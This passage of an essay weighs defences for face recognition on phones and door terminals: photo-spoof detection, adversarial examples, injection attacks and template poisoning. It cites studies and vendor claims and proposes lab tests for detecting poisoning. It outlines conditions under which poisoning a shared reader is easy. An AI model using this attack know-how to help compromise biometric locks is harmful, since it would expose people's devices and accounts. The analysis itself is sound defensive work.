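At equal cost, the detector would be the better purchase only if poisoners made up more than 37% of the thieves, and nothing suggests that their share is close to that. PAD should therefore come first for a phone that a printed photograph can open.

Laboratory results may also exaggerate the threat from adversarial examples. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that images designed to avoid recognition often worked less well once they were aligned and cropped as in deployed systems, although adapted attacks regained much of the loss. Kilany and Mahfouz call protection against adversarial examples a complex and ongoing challenge, and a vendor may prefer to wait rather than lose a lot of accuracy to a method that attackers could soon get around.

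Printed photographs fooled 63% of the phones that Which? tested in 2025, so many manufacturers still need to improve PAD before they turn to other attacks. Some specialists think PAD is already good enough for the industry to move on. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, the specialist Allgrove calls PAD systems "fairly mature at this point and effective these days" and describes injection attacks as the industry's main fear in 2026. That may hold for the better products in remote identity checks, but not for phones as a whole.

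Microsoft makes a similar argument about isolation. According to TechSpot, it told *Forbes* that an attacker must already have administrator access to plant a template, and that ESS protects against this. The argument is sound for a home computer but weaker for a company, where a planted template also gives the attacker access to the victim's network account.

Phone manufacturers have good reason to delay adversarial training, which greatly reduces accuracy and does little against masks or glasses. They have much less reason to delay defences with almost no drawbacks. Apple has made learned samples expire since 2017, so other manufacturers can hardly call this impractical. Apple and Google have already stopped simple photographs from fooling their systems, so they can no longer cite that work as a reason to postpone other defences.

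Door terminals may need different priorities from phones. An attacker doesn't have to steal a shared reader, and an employee can stand in front of it every day without arousing suspicion. If the reader learns from every accepted face and no guard is present, poisoning it takes much less effort than poisoning a phone.

### Neglect or sound priorities

Interviews with developers suggest that some don't know about these attacks, though the evidence is not specific to face recognition. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of developers rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning. The paper attributes this partly to universities teaching students little about the security of machine learning.

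The largest companies appear to have weighed at least some of the risks, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the gaps in their defences. Google's test guidance mentions attacks with lights and patterns and explains why it leaves them out. Apple's expiry rule limits poisoning, though Apple may have adopted it for another reason, and Microsoft developed ESS before ERNW planted its template. The interviews may be a better guide to smaller makers that build a product around someone else's network, but no survey of such companies appears to be public.

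Incident data could show whether the companies chose well, but no confirmed case of a criminal poisoning a face template appears to be public. Such attacks may be rare, or a moderate number may have happened without the victims noticing. If money disappears, the victim's bank sees a payment that her own phone approved, and may conclude that she made it or shared her PIN.

Banks and phone makers could look for cases among customers who say they did not approve a payment made with their face. A laboratory could get an answer sooner by testing current products with template updating left on. FIDO's test equipment already stores templates and login samples for later comparison. Testers could compare each impostor's samples with the template before and after a series of attempted injections, and count the impostors whom the product refused before but accepts afterwards.
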